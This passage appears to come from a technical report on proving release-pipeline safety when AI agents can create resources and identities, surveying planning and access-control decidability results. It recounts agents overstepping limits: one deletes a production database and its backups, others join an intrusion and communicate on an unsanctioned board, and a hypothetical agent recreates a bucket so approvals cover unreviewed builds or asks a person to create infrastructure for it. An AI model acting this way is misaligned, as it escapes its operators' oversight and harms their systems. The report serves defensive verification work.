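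An agent can undermine a deployment model without increasing the number of resources, by deleting one and recreating it. Suppose the company's agent deletes the artifact bucket and creates another with the same name and settings. The account still has one bucket, which matches the model. But the new bucket is empty, so the agent reruns the pipeline and stores the results under the old build names. If a separate system records the reviewer's approvals by name, those approvals now apply to files the reviewer has never examined.

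The contents behind an approved name have changed, even though neither bucket allowed anyone to overwrite a build. Counting resources would not reveal the change. To detect it, the company would have to compare the identifiers or creation times of its resources, or tie each approval to a cryptographic hash of the build's contents.

### Beyond the operator's own accounts

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation during a July test had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. It also reported that hundreds of the agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was mainly an intrusion, so it is limited evidence about agents creating infrastructure, but it shows that a group of agents can use systems that an inventory of the operator's own cloud account would not cover.

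An agent can get unlisted infrastructure created without a break-in by asking a person to create it. The agent on DN42 began by asking a volunteer to create registry entries. Had someone agreed, the entries would have appeared under that person's identity, and no restriction on the agent's AWS key would have affected them. Inside a company, an agent whose role cannot create a public endpoint could similarly ask a developer whose role can, and the provider would receive an ordinary request from a person with permission. A rule that limits what anyone may create in the account is therefore stronger than one that limits only the agent.

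### A deletion is a different fault

In perhaps the best-known accident with a cloud agent in 2026, the agent deleted data and created no infrastructure. lifeof_jer, the founder of the software company PocketOS, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that a forum user copied. According to the post, the coding assistant Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with one API call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

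A deployment model would list that database, so its disappearance makes a different premise of the proof false, namely that listed resources keep their settings and links. The fault is also much easier to detect, because a tool that looks up each listed resource will find the database missing.

The two faults call for different restrictions. AWS and Microsoft ban deletion by their operations agents. Such a ban would prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS if the agent had no other way to reach the provider, but it would not have prevented the duplicated stacks on DN42.

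### Tests of whether models can obtain computing resources

Researchers have tested parts of this ability directly, mostly because they worry that models could copy themselves and escape human control. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, installing the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. The researchers tested five leading models of the time on the benchmark's 20 families of tasks.

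Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The scoring was generous, since a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. Models could already rent servers from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass some providers' identity checks for new customers and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

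Those results are old for this field. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that leading models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the weaknesses Black and colleagues found are a poor guide to what an agent cannot do at the end of 2026.

Identity checks also matter much less in the situation where this proof has to hold. They hinder a model that has to open its own account, but an agent with a company's credentials already has access to an account with a payment method attached, and only needs to send an API call that its role permits. The tests set a harder problem than the company's agent faces, although they remain relevant to infrastructure created outside the company's account.

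In a 2025 study of cloud management, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues built four prototype agents, one for each of the four ways of changing a cloud account. The agents' performance varied with the interface and the task.

All these tests measure whether an agent can obtain or manage resources when told to. They do not measure how often it would create something unnecessary while doing another job. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies from 2026, is more relevant to that question. Researchers gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, storage and system-level tools, then observed them dealing with people and with one another. They recorded several kinds of failure, including uncontrolled resource consumption. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence about agents that run continuously and can modify their own infrastructure, and case studies cannot show how often agents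 create unnecessary resources.

### From these cases to a verified pipeline

None of the accounts describes a formally verified deployment. Nobody appears to have documented an agent breaking a proved property by creating an unlisted resource, so applying the DN42 or Kiro case to a verified release pipeline requires inference.

The same mechanism applies to a company with a verified deployment model, because the proof does not affect the provider's permission check. If the company's agent holds a role that can create endpoints, its call to create one will succeed, as the DN42 agent's calls did. This part of the inference assumes only that the agent has the permission and requires no assumption about its behavior.

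The recorded cases are a poor guide to how often this would happen at a company with a verified deployment model. The DN42 operator gave an agent full access to AWS and apparently did not look at the account for a day. A company that proves properties of its deployment probably takes more care with credentials, so the same behaviour should be rarer there. But the people who wrote the proof and the people who grant permissions may work in different teams, and a company that believes its pipeline is verified might feel less need to watch it.

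The published cases are also a skewed sample, because most were discovered through their cost or an outage. A small function with a public endpoint costs almost nothing when few people use it, and it doesn't interrupt other services. The company's test endpoint would probably never have added enough to a bill for anyone to question it.

A large bill also does not prove that an agent created anything. InfoQ discusses DN42 alongside a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 for a single day. Thieves had used stolen access keys to run Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. This required no new servers, so a search for unlisted resources might have found nothing at the agency. Searching for unusual spending instead would have missed the test endpoint.

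## Putting creation into the model: one action and sequences of actions

None of the four actions in the company's deployment model creates a resource, so the model cannot represent a second endpoint or a second copy of the template. The natural fix is to add creation to the list of actions and prove the release rule again. This works well for a single API call but is much harder for sequences of calls, because one call can set up the conditions that another needs.

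### A language for API calls

Cauli and colleagues designed a language for this purpose in their 2022 paper on actions. It builds on their core-closed knowledge bases, which describe the declared resources completely and leave everything else open. An action in the language stands for an API call that changes something. It has a name, parameters for the caller to fill in, and an effect on the declared configuration. Effects consist of four basic operations:

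- add facts about an existing resource;
- remove facts about an existing resource;
- add a new resource, together with its first facts;
- remove a resource and all its facts.

An action can chain these operations and make any of them depend on a query. The query selects the resources that meet a condition, and the operation applies to each one. If the query finds nothing, the operation does nothing. For example, a bucket may have several encryption rules, so the action that removes its encryption first looks up those rules and then removes each one.

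The paper's simplest example of creation is

createBucket(x, y) = new x: { Bucket(x), accessControl(x, y) }.

The caller chooses a name x and an access setting y, such as Private or PublicRead. If the caller chooses DataBucket and Private, the configuration gains a resource called DataBucket and two facts about it: it is a bucket, and its access setting is Private. The name comes from a reserve of unused names. Creation removes a name from the reserve, and deletion returns it.

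An action can leave the model inconsistent in two ways. It can take away something that the provider's rules require, as when every bucket must have a logging configuration and an action deletes one. This usually means that the engineers have described the API call wrongly. An action can also contradict what the engineers assume about resources outside the template. Suppose they assume that no bucket used for storing logs is public, and they know that an existing bucket b is public. The action

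createBucketWithLogging(x, y) = new x: { Bucket(x), logsTo(x, y) }

creates a bucket x that sends its logs to y. If the caller chooses b for y, then b becomes a log store, which the assumption says cannot be public. The engineers now have to drop the assumption or forbid the call.

### Checking one action from one configuration

Static verification, as Cauli and colleagues define it, asks whether an action leaves the answers to a query unchanged, whatever parameters the caller chooses. Write K for the description of the deployment, q for the query and a for the action. Then a preserves q over K if

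answers(q, K) = answers(q, K after a(v)) for every choice of values v.

For the release rule, a suitable query is "which public endpoints serve a build without approval?" No endpoint does in the starting configuration, so an action that preserves this query cannot cause a violation. If there were already a violation, an action that repaired it would also fail the check, because it would change the query's answer.

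The model can also include an action createEndpoint(x, y), which creates a public endpoint x that serves build y. If y has no approval, the answer to the query changes from none to x, and the action fails. With this action in the model, the engineers would have found the problem with the agent's test endpoint before giving the agent its permissions.

The caller can choose from an unlimited supply of names, yet the check is finite, because all unused names are interchangeable. If a call with the new name "test-7" causes a violation, the same call with "test-8" causes one too, since neither the configuration nor the query mentions either name. An action with two parameters needs two new names at most, in case the caller fills both parameters with something new. With n known objects and k parameters, the number of cases is at most

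(n + k)ᵏ.

The release pipeline has seven listed items and, in the earlier example, three builds. That makes ten objects, so createEndpoint needs at most (10 + 2)² = 144 cases. In each case a program applies the action, tests the result for contradictions and compares the query's answers.

For a given action and query, k is fixed, so the number of cases grows only polynomially with the size of the configuration. The work in each case also grows polynomially, so Cauli and colleagues conclude that the whole check takes polynomial time. Even so, a two-parameter action in an account with 10,000 objects has about 100 million cases, although a well-written program would skip most of them because a parameter that takes a build can only be filled by a build.

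### Two actions that pass separately and fail together

Suppose the developers want to show colleagues unfinished work, and they give the agent two more actions:

makePreview(x) = new x: { Bucket(x), preview(x) }

publishPreviews() = for every x with Bucket(x) ∧ preview(x): add public(x)

The first creates a private bucket under an unused name and puts an unreviewed build in it. The second finds every preview bucket and gives each one a public web address, which makes it a public endpoint. The starting configuration contains no preview buckets.

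Each action passes static verification on its own. After makePreview, the new bucket holds an unapproved build, but the public cannot reach it. If the agent calls only publishPreviews, the query finds no preview buckets and nothing happens. But if the agent calls makePreview and then publishPreviews, the unapproved build becomes public.

The second action is easy to misjudge. It has no parameters, so the check covers only one case, in which the action does nothing. Whether the action is dangerous depends entirely on what other actions have left in the account.

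The company could repeat the check before every call, using the configuration at that moment. Then publishPreviews would fail as soon as a preview bucket existed. But this requires a program that intercepts every call and an up-to-date description of the account, including whatever other people and agents have just created. It also gives the company no proof in advance.

### Searching through sequences

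To prove safety in advance, the engineers must check whether any sequence of permitted calls leads from the starting configuration to a bad one. AI researchers call this a planning problem, where a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Here the goal is a violation. Engineers can also use planning to look for repairs. In one of Cauli and colleagues' examples, the goal is to encrypt a bucket with a key that the provider replaces regularly. One plan turns on regular replacement for the existing key, while another creates a new key, turns on regular replacement for it and attaches it to the bucket.

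If the supply of new objects is unlimited, the planning problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can always stop with the right answer for every starting configuration, list of actions and goal. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) explains that part of the task is still possible. A program that tries every sequence of one call, then every sequence of two, and so on will eventually find a bad sequence if one exists. If none exists, the program may run for ever, and in general nobody can tell whether it needs more time or will never finish. A company therefore cannot rely on this search to prove that its deployment is safe.

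The problem is undecidable because created objects can serve as memory. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape divided into cells. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine and input, whether the machine will reach its accepting state. Corrêa and colleagues represent each cell as an object, and one of their actions creates a new cell whenever the machine moves past the last existing cell.

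In a cloud account, a bucket could stand for a cell on a Turing machine's tape, a tag on the bucket for the symbol in that cell, and a link to another bucket for the next cell. A final action could publish an unapproved build when the machine reaches its accepting state. An algorithm that could always predict whether such a build would become public could also predict whether any Turing machine would reach its accepting state, which is impossible. The argument fails if the number of buckets is fixed, because the tape can no longer grow. The difficulty, as Ahmetaj, Calvanese and colleagues (2014) explain in *Managing Change in Graph-structured Data Using Description Logics (long version with appendix)*, is that nobody can know in advance how many new objects a plan will need.

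*Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* (Corrêa, 2025) proves that the problem remains undecidable even if actions only add facts and never remove any. AWS and Microsoft place a looser restriction on their operations agents, which cannot delete but can still replace one setting with another, so their bans on deletion do not make the problem decidable either.

With a fixed, finite set of objects, the problem becomes a search through a graph. Each possible configuration is a node, each call is an edge from one node to another, and the question is whether any path leads from the start to a bad node. The number of nodes is at most exponential in the number of objects. Suppose ten names are available for preview buckets. Each name may be unused, belong to a private bucket or belong to a public one. Together with the 24 states of the original model, this gives

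24 × 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 million

configurations. With forty names there would be about 3 × 10²⁰. Ahmetaj and colleagues showed that such a search needs an amount of memory that grows only polynomially, although it may take exponential time.

A search with ten names covers only sequences that create ten or fewer preview buckets. Even if it finds no violation, an eleventh bucket might make one possible, unless a quota or something else in the account prevents anyone from creating it.

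Cauli and colleagues' search algorithm also needs an adjustment when engineers use it to look for violations. It discards any call that would contradict the provider's rules or the engineers' assumptions about the surroundings, which makes sense in a search for repairs. But AWS does not check calls against a customer's private assumptions, so it might well carry out the call that sends logs to a public bucket. A search for violations should report a call that contradicts those assumptions as a possible problem instead of discarding it.

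### Does undecidability matter for one deployment?

An engineer might object that undecidability concerns all possible deployments, while her company has only one, which releases a web application and isn't designed to simulate a Turing machine. The flaw in the preview actions appears after two calls, so even a crude search would find it immediately.

A search may also have far fewer cases to cover than the number of configurations suggests. If forty preview buckets differ only in their names, the search needs to record only how many are private and how many are public. That gives 861 combinations, compared with 3⁴⁰ if it treats every name separately.

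*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) notes that planning researchers usually also judge methods by their performance on benchmark problems, whatever the theoretical worst case. When Corrêa and colleagues added object creation to an existing planner, Powerlifted, it performed better than when they had to declare every possible object beforehand.

The engineer is right that the theorem does not rule out a proof about her own deployment. But a planner that is good at finding plans is not necessarily good at proving that none exists. If new resources are unlimited and a search has found nothing after a week, the company has some evidence of safety but no proof.

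One response is to restrict the actions until the question becomes decidable. Access control researchers tried this for decades with a similar undecidable problem, determining who can obtain which rights. According to *On the Decidability of the Safety Problem for Access Control Policies*, the restricted models they found were not expressive enough for practical systems.

### Checking from every configuration that satisfies the rule

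The engineers can better avoid the search by using an invariant, as in the original proof of the release rule. They state the rule for all resources of a type, including any that do not exist yet, and check that each action preserves the rule from every configuration in which it holds, not just the current one. The same induction then covers any sequence of those actions, however many resources they create.

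Ahmetaj and colleagues also use the name static verification for this stronger check. Their method works backwards from the rule as it must hold after the action. It replaces each relation in the rule with a description of that relation in terms of the configuration before the action. For endpoints, the release rule is

∀e ∀b (serves(e, b) → approved(b)).

After createEndpoint(x, y), an endpoint e serves a build b if it did so before, or if e is x and b is y. Substituting this into the rule gives

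∀e ∀b ((serves(e, b) ∨ (e = x ∧ b = y)) → approved(b)).

This holds exactly when the earlier configuration already satisfied the release rule and build y had approval in it. The release rule does not guarantee that y had approval, so createEndpoint fails the check. The calculation also shows engineers that they can repair the action by letting it run only when y has approval. The action then preserves the rule from every configuration, however many endpoints the account has.

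The same check also reveals a flaw in publishPreviews. A configuration with one private preview bucket satisfies the release rule, but after publishPreviews runs, it no longer does. The engineers can find this flaw by examining the action alone, without searching through sequences of actions or guessing how many buckets the agent might create.

The stronger check can still require a lot of computation, and how much depends on the language in which the engineers write their rules. Ahmetaj and colleagues studied two such languages. For the more expressive one, the hardest cases take at least exponential time. For the simpler one, the check is about as hard as showing that a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can never be true, a task that modern solvers often handle well.

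*SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)* (Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graph data. In full SHACL, checking even a single action is undecidable, so engineers would have to use a restricted part of the language. The researchers built a prototype and tested it on randomly generated constraints and actions. Its running time grew linearly as they lengthened the list of actions from 1 to 200 with ten constraint definitions, but exponentially as they raised the number of definitions from 10 to 70 with 20 actions.

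These tests suggest that the number of rules matters more than the number of actions, which would suit a company with one short release rule. However, the tests did not involve cloud deployments, and the prototype could only add and remove links.

AWS already enforces a rule of this kind for storage buckets. Its *S3 Block Public Access* describes a setting that prevents public access to all current and future buckets in an account or organisation. AWS enforces part of this setting at the time of the call, by rejecting requests to attach a public access list to a bucket when the relevant option is on (*PublicAccessBlockConfiguration*).

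A bucket's policy can also allow public access, and working out what a policy permits takes some logical reasoning. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated method that Amazon uses on millions of policies a day to detect unintended public access.

With this setting on for the whole account, publishPreviews could not make a preview bucket public. But the setting would not block the endpoint the agent created for the business partner's test, because that endpoint forwards requests to a function, not a bucket. An invariant for the release rule has to cover every type of resource that can serve a build to the public.

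### What the invariant costs

An invariant forbids some actions that could never cause harm. Suppose the company withdraws makePreview, and nothing else can create a preview bucket. Then publishPreviews is harmless, but it still fails the check, because the check covers configurations that contain a preview bucket even if no sequence of calls can produce one.

The engineers can make publishPreviews pass by strengthening the invariant to "the release rule holds and there are no preview buckets", but then makePreview fails. They can therefore keep either action, but not both as written. Finding the right addition is harder in a larger model. No algorithm can find a suitable and checkable invariant for every safe deployment, because such an algorithm would solve the undecidable planning problem.

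Rules about a whole resource type also affect resources that should be exempt. A company may deliberately make a bucket of product photographs public for its website, but an account-wide block on public buckets would block access to it too. AWS advises customers to check that their applications work without public access before turning the setting on.

The proof also depends on a complete list of actions, and providers keep adding API operations. In April 2022, for example, AWS introduced public web addresses for individual Lambda functions. A proof based on a list of every way to create a public endpoint as of March 2022 would not have covered the new operation.

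Broad permissions make this worse. AWS's published policy for its operations agent allows every action outside nine services, so a new operation in any other service falls within the policy's maximum permissions as soon as AWS adds it. If a role instead names each permitted operation, the provider refuses new ones until an administrator adds them, which gives the engineers time to update the model. The list must also include calls that create identities.

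Even operations already on the list can change. In the 2022 model of createBucket, a caller can create a public bucket by choosing PublicRead. But AWS's *ACCT.08* states that buckets created since 28 April 2023 block public access by default. The old description makes createBucket look more dangerous than it now is, which would at worst cause a false alarm. If a provider instead made a default more permissive, an action could become unsafe while the old model still classed it as safe. The engineers therefore need to review their descriptions whenever the provider changes an operation, and recheck any action whose effect has changed.

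## When an agent can create new identities and grant them rights

Unlike a new storage bucket, which does nothing until some identity uses it, a new role can make API calls of its own. It may therefore be able to create more resources, or even more roles, and pass rights on to them. The company's engineers need to know both what the agent's role may do today and which rights could ever reach the roles it creates, directly or through other roles. Computer scientists began working on this problem in the 1970s for operating systems, where the identities were users and running programs and the resources were mostly files.

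### The access matrix and the safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (anything that can act) and a column for each object (anything a subject can act on). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. Every subject is also an object, because one subject may have rights over another.

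The release pipeline has four subjects and seven objects. Its matrix might look like this, leaving out the columns for the four subjects, which are empty:

| | Repository | Artifact bucket | Public endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | write | | |
| Build pipeline | read | write | |
| Reviewer | | approve | |
| Service | | read | serve |

Commands change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of operations. There are six operations: enter a right in a cell, delete a right, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object. Two commands are enough to let the agent create roles and share its access with them:

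createRole(x, y): create subject y; enter *own* in (x, y).

shareWrite(x, y, z): if *own* is in (x, y) and *write* is in (x, z), enter *write* in (y, z).

The agent's role uses the first command to create a role called "tester", which adds a row and a column to the matrix. It uses the second to give "tester" write access to the repository. "Tester" can then create roles the same way.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right in a cell that lacked it. Here, a new role can get *write* after two commands, but *serve* can never spread, because neither command adds it to any cell.

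In most systems, the question has a trivial answer if the matrix includes an administrator, because an administrator can grant any right to anyone. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting trusted subjects, such as the administrator, from the matrix before asking the question. The answer then shows what everyone else could do without the administrator's help.

### A matrix that works as a computer

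Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of subjects and their rights, both of which commands can create. The proof that planning with object creation is undecidable uses a similar construction.

Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One subject also has a right that names the machine's current state, which shows that the machine is reading that cell. The last subject has a right called *end*. If the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state q at the second cell, the matrix is:

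| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's rule for this situation is to write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command tests whether s₁ owns s₂ and whether s₂ has the rights q and X over itself. If so, it replaces q and X with Y and gives s₁ the right p over itself. When the machine moves past the end of its tape, another command creates a new subject and moves *end* to it.

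At most one command can run at any point, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

Analysing each system separately doesn't get around this. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine, so for some fixed list of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

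### Restrictions that help and restrictions that don't

Researchers then looked for limits on commands that would make the question decidable. The table combines results from the 1976 paper with later ones summarised in Sandhu's *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* (1991) and a UC Davis course handout, *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017).

| Restriction on commands | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
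|---|---|
| None | No |
| No creation | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| No deletion or destruction | No, even if each command tests at most two rights |
| At most one test per command, and no destruction | Yes |
| One operation per command | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |

Without creation the matrix keeps its size, so it has finitely many possible contents. PSPACE-complete means that the problem is among the hardest that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the system. It probably takes exponential time. If the release pipeline uses five rights (read, write, approve, serve and own), its 4 × 7 cells allow

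2^(4 × 7 × 5) = 2¹⁴⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴²

different matrices, though the commands could reach only some of them. Harrison and colleagues point out that every real system limits how many objects it can hold. That makes safety decidable in principle, but not easy to decide.

Removing deletion while keeping creation doesn't help. Limiting each command to one test helps, but it rules out ordinary commands such as shareWrite, which must check both that the giver owns the new role and that the giver has the right it is giving away.

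*The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) explains a less obvious drawback of allowing only one operation per command. A command that creates a role can't also record who created it, so nothing distinguishes one creator's roles from another's. The command createRole breaks this limit because it both creates a role and enters *own*.

### Errors in the 1976 paper

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the original paper, one of which several textbooks had repeated. Neither error invalidates the undecidability theorem.

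One error is the assumption, in the proof about commands with a single operation, that a search for leaks can ignore deletions. Under the paper's definition, a leak occurs whenever a command enters a right in a cell that lacks it at that moment. Suppose a subject already has a right, and the only commands remove that right and restore it. Restoring the right counts as a leak, and it can happen only after the deletion. Tripunitara and Li give a longer proof that reaches the original conclusion.

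The other error concerns the narrower question of whether a right can leak to one particular object. The 1976 paper offered a translation of this question into the general one, but Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in it. They supplied a translation in the opposite direction, which shows that the narrower question is undecidable too. They also repaired a small gap in the main proof, which did not cover machines that start in their final state.

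They recommend a simpler definition, under which a system is unsafe if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. This suits the company better. If the agent's role loses its write access to the repository and later regains it, nobody has gained anything new. The question is still undecidable under this definition, but the original proof about single operations becomes correct. With g rights, |S| subjects and |O| objects at the start, it shows that a shortest route to a leak takes at most

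g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands before the leak itself. For the release pipeline that is 5 × 5 × 8 + 1 = 201.

### Take-grant: a fast answer for simple policies

Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder's take-grant model from the 1970s allows unlimited creation and still has a fast test for safety. It achieves this by fixing the commands in advance. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a graph in which an arrow from one item to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Subjects can change the graph in four ways:

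- *take*: if x has the right *take* over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z;
- *grant*: if x has the right *grant* over y, x can give y any right that x has over z;
- *create*: x can create a new item and have any rights over it;
- *remove*: x can give up rights that it has.

In this model, creation lets rights travel in both directions along any *take* or *grant* arrow between two subjects that cooperate. Suppose x has *take* over y and some right over z. The *take* rule moves rights from y to x, but y can still gain the right over z by creating a new item v, with *take* and *grant* rights over it. Then x takes from y the right to grant to v and gives v the right over z, and y takes that right from v.

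An island is a largest possible group of subjects joined by such arrows, and every member can obtain any right that another member has. Rights can also pass between islands along certain paths through passive objects. To decide whether x can ever obtain a right over z, a program looks for a holder of that right and a suitable chain of islands leading to x. The program needs only the starting graph, no matter how many items the subjects might create later, and its running time grows linearly with the size of that graph.

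This analysis assumes that all subjects cooperate, which is reasonable for roles that one agent controls but not for the reviewer. Bishop also describes a linear-time test for theft, which determines whether x can obtain the right even if nobody who had it at the start grants it to anyone.

However, the model is too coarse to express many policies. If the agent's role has *grant* over a test role, the two belong to one island and can share everything, so the company can't state that test roles may write to a bucket but must never be able to serve the public.

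### Giving each identity a fixed type

The schematic protection model, from 1988, can express that kind of rule. Sandhu, in *The Schematic Protection Model*, gives every subject and object a type that never changes, and an administrator writes the policy in terms of types. A subject can copy a right to another subject only if three conditions hold:

- it has the right in a copyable form;
- there is a link between the two subjects, which depends on the rights they have over themselves and each other;
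- a filter allows rights of that kind to pass from the first subject's type to the second's.

The administrator also decides which types may create which. When a parent creates a child, the two can gain rights only over themselves and each other, so a new role doesn't start with access to the rest of the account.

These rules define a creation graph, with an arrow from one type to another if subjects of the first may create subjects or objects of the second. If the graph has no cycles, safety is decidable. Two children of the same type and parent are interchangeable, so the analysis needs only one of them. A program lets every subject create one child of each permitted type, and repeats this for the children until nothing new can be created. It then copies rights wherever the rules allow until copying changes nothing. A subject that lacks the right in question at that point can never acquire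 it.

The analysis leaves out deletion. Sandhu justifies this with a restoration principle. Under it, a policy can let people revoke a right or delete an identity as long as someone could restore the right or create an equivalent identity, so revocation doesn't change the worst case.

### An agent role, a test role and a service

Suppose the company uses three types of identity. An agent role may create test roles, a test role may create services, and a service may create nothing. The creation graph is

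agent role → test role → service.

The example starts with one agent role, A, and the listed service, L. Both have the right *serve* over the listed endpoint. An administrator gave A the right in copyable form so that A could help with tests. A creator can pass rights to its children. The filters let *serve* go from an agent role to a test role in copyable form, and from a test role to a service. To keep the example small, nobody can create another endpoint.

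In the first stage of the analysis, A creates a test role T, and T creates a service V. In the second, A copies *serve* to T, and T copies it to V. V, an unlisted service, can now put an unreviewed build at the public endpoint. Each rule looks harmless alone because A never deals directly with services and T starts without *serve*.

The company can repair the policy by no longer letting a test role pass *serve* to a service. When the engineers repeat the analysis, the right reaches T and stops there. The result covers any number of test roles and services, although the program created only one of each.

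Now suppose the agent wants helpers, and the company lets agent roles create more agent roles. This adds an arrow from a type to itself, which Sandhu calls a loop. Safety remains decidable if creation along the loop is *attenuating*, which requires two things:

- every right the child receives at creation, the parent receives too;
- if the parent receives a right over the child, it also receives that right over itself.

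The purpose is to keep a child from being more powerful than its parent. The program then needs only one more subject, a second agent role, for a total of five. The repaired policy is still safe.

If a service could run its own agent, and so create an agent role, the arrows would form a longer cycle, from agent role to test role to service and back, and the program's first stage would never end. Sandhu reports that safety is undecidable for policies with arbitrary cycles, so no other program could decide safety for all such policies either.

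The company could still prove its own policy safe using the invariant that no service except L has *serve*. No filter lets that right pass to a service, and creation gives a new service no rights over the endpoint. Copying and creation therefore preserve the invariant, even if the graph has a cycle.

In 1991 Sandhu judged that cycles longer than a loop hardly ever arise in practice. He was thinking of organisations in which, for example, security officers create users and users create files. Software agents that launch services, which in turn launch agents, may well make such cycles more common.

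Sandhu's work on the typed access matrix model suggests that fixed types are crucial. Adding them to a version of the 1976 model without deletion makes safety decidable under similar limits on creation. Deciding safety in this case is NP-hard, but he also describes a simplified version where it can be tested in polynomial time.

### A 2025 analysis of a current standard

A more recent model, next-generation access control (NGAC), grew out of research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and is now an American national standard. It uses a graph in which arrows connect users to attributes such as "teacher", and connect those attributes to attributes of resources. A user can access a resource if a path of arrows leads from the user to the resource and includes an arrow labelled with the relevant right. Commands can add and remove parts of the graph.

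*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as safe if no sequence of commands gives any user new access. The paper proves that deciding whether a system is safe is coNP-complete. An unsafe system has a sequence of commands that shows it is unsafe, which a program can check quickly, but a safe system may have no comparably short proof. The paper also shows that a fast algorithm for deciding safety could decide whether a given network can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, a famously hard problem.

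The question is decidable in this model because every future user, attribute and resource must come from a finite pool specified in advance. The result therefore doesn't cover an agent that can create new identities without limit. The model also allows only one operation per command.

Tan and colleagues offer an algorithm that is much faster than searching through all sets of arrows, but its worst-case time still grows roughly as 1.45^(n²) for n possible entities. With ten entities that is about 10¹⁶, compared with 10³⁰ for the exhaustive search. They expect real systems to come close to the worst case, because organisations often have small groups of mutually exclusive attributes, such as teacher, student and staff.

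The algorithm also needs exclusions to work in both directions. Suppose a user may join group A only while A has no link to group B, but nothing stops someone from adding that link later. The algorithm assumes that the membership and the link can never exist together, so it would miss the access the user gains through B.

### How far the theory applies to commercial clouds

None of these papers models the permission system of a commercial cloud. Roles correspond closely to subjects, resources to objects and API calls to commands. A cloud in which roles can create roles and write their permissions has the features that the undecidability proof uses. But proving a theorem about a particular cloud would require a model of its actual rules, including its limits on how many roles an account can hold.

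Cloud policies can make a permission depend on conditions such as the time, the caller's network or a label on the resource. Engineers can fit these conditions into the older models by assuming that the agent can meet all of them. This assumption only adds possible behaviour to the model, so a finding that the account is safe still holds, but it also produces more false alarms.

Denials are harder to model. In most clouds, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it, so removing a denial can open up access. Sandhu's models and the 1976 model test only whether rights are present and cannot express a denial. The NGAC model includes prohibitions, but the definition of access that Tan and colleagues use ignores them. If a command removed the prohibition that kept the agent away from the endpoint, their analysis would not count this as new access. A cautious model would therefore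 include only denials that the agent cannot remove or avoid.

The decidability results for Sandhu's models assume that a subject's type never changes, so a label that the agent can edit can't serve as a type. A role's name may work if the cloud doesn't let anyone change it. The filters also need a counterpart that applies to roles created later, such as a rule that every new role must have a cap on its rights.

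The biggest gap is that a role without a certain right may be able to ask a service that has it to do the work. The role never acquires the right, so the answer to the safety question is reassuring even though the role achieves the same effect. Bishop similarly distinguishes transferring authority from transferring information. For example, someone can show a document to a user who has no right to open it. He adds separate rules to trace where information can flow.

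The release rule is largely about this second kind of movement. In the listed pipeline, the agent's code reaches the public through the pipeline and the service, although the agent's role never has the right to serve anything. If the engineers treated every request to a service as full use of that service's rights, they would immediately get a false alarm, because the model would leave out the service's check for the reviewer's approval. They need an analysis of rights to show that no new identity can serve the public or record an approval. They also need the original model of the four actions to show what the listed service does with the code it receives.

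## Quotas: limits on how many resources can exist

The undecidability proofs for resource creation and identity creation both depend on an unlimited supply of new objects. A quota removes that supply by limiting how many resources of a kind can exist or how fast anyone can create them.

Quotas can help with verification, by letting a program check every case and finish, and with safety, by reducing the harm an agent can do. A quota can provide one benefit without the other. For example, a quota of a million functions would make many questions decidable in principle but prevent almost no harm. Even a quota of one, which would make checking easy, would still let the agent create its test function.

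### Systems that keep receiving new data

Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012) worked out much of the theory in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*. Their systems have a database, a list of actions that change it, and external services that the actions can call. A service may return a value that has never appeared before, and the action then stores it in the database. Creating a cloud resource works much like this. When someone rents a server, the provider returns a new identifier, and an identical second request returns a different one.

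No algorithm can verify every such system, even for properties as simple as "p always holds", where p is one yes-or-no fact about the current state. Engineers can write the release rule as a property of this form.

### Run bounds and state bounds

Two kinds of limit make verification decidable again. Write A(s) for the set of objects present in state s. A system has a *state bound* b if

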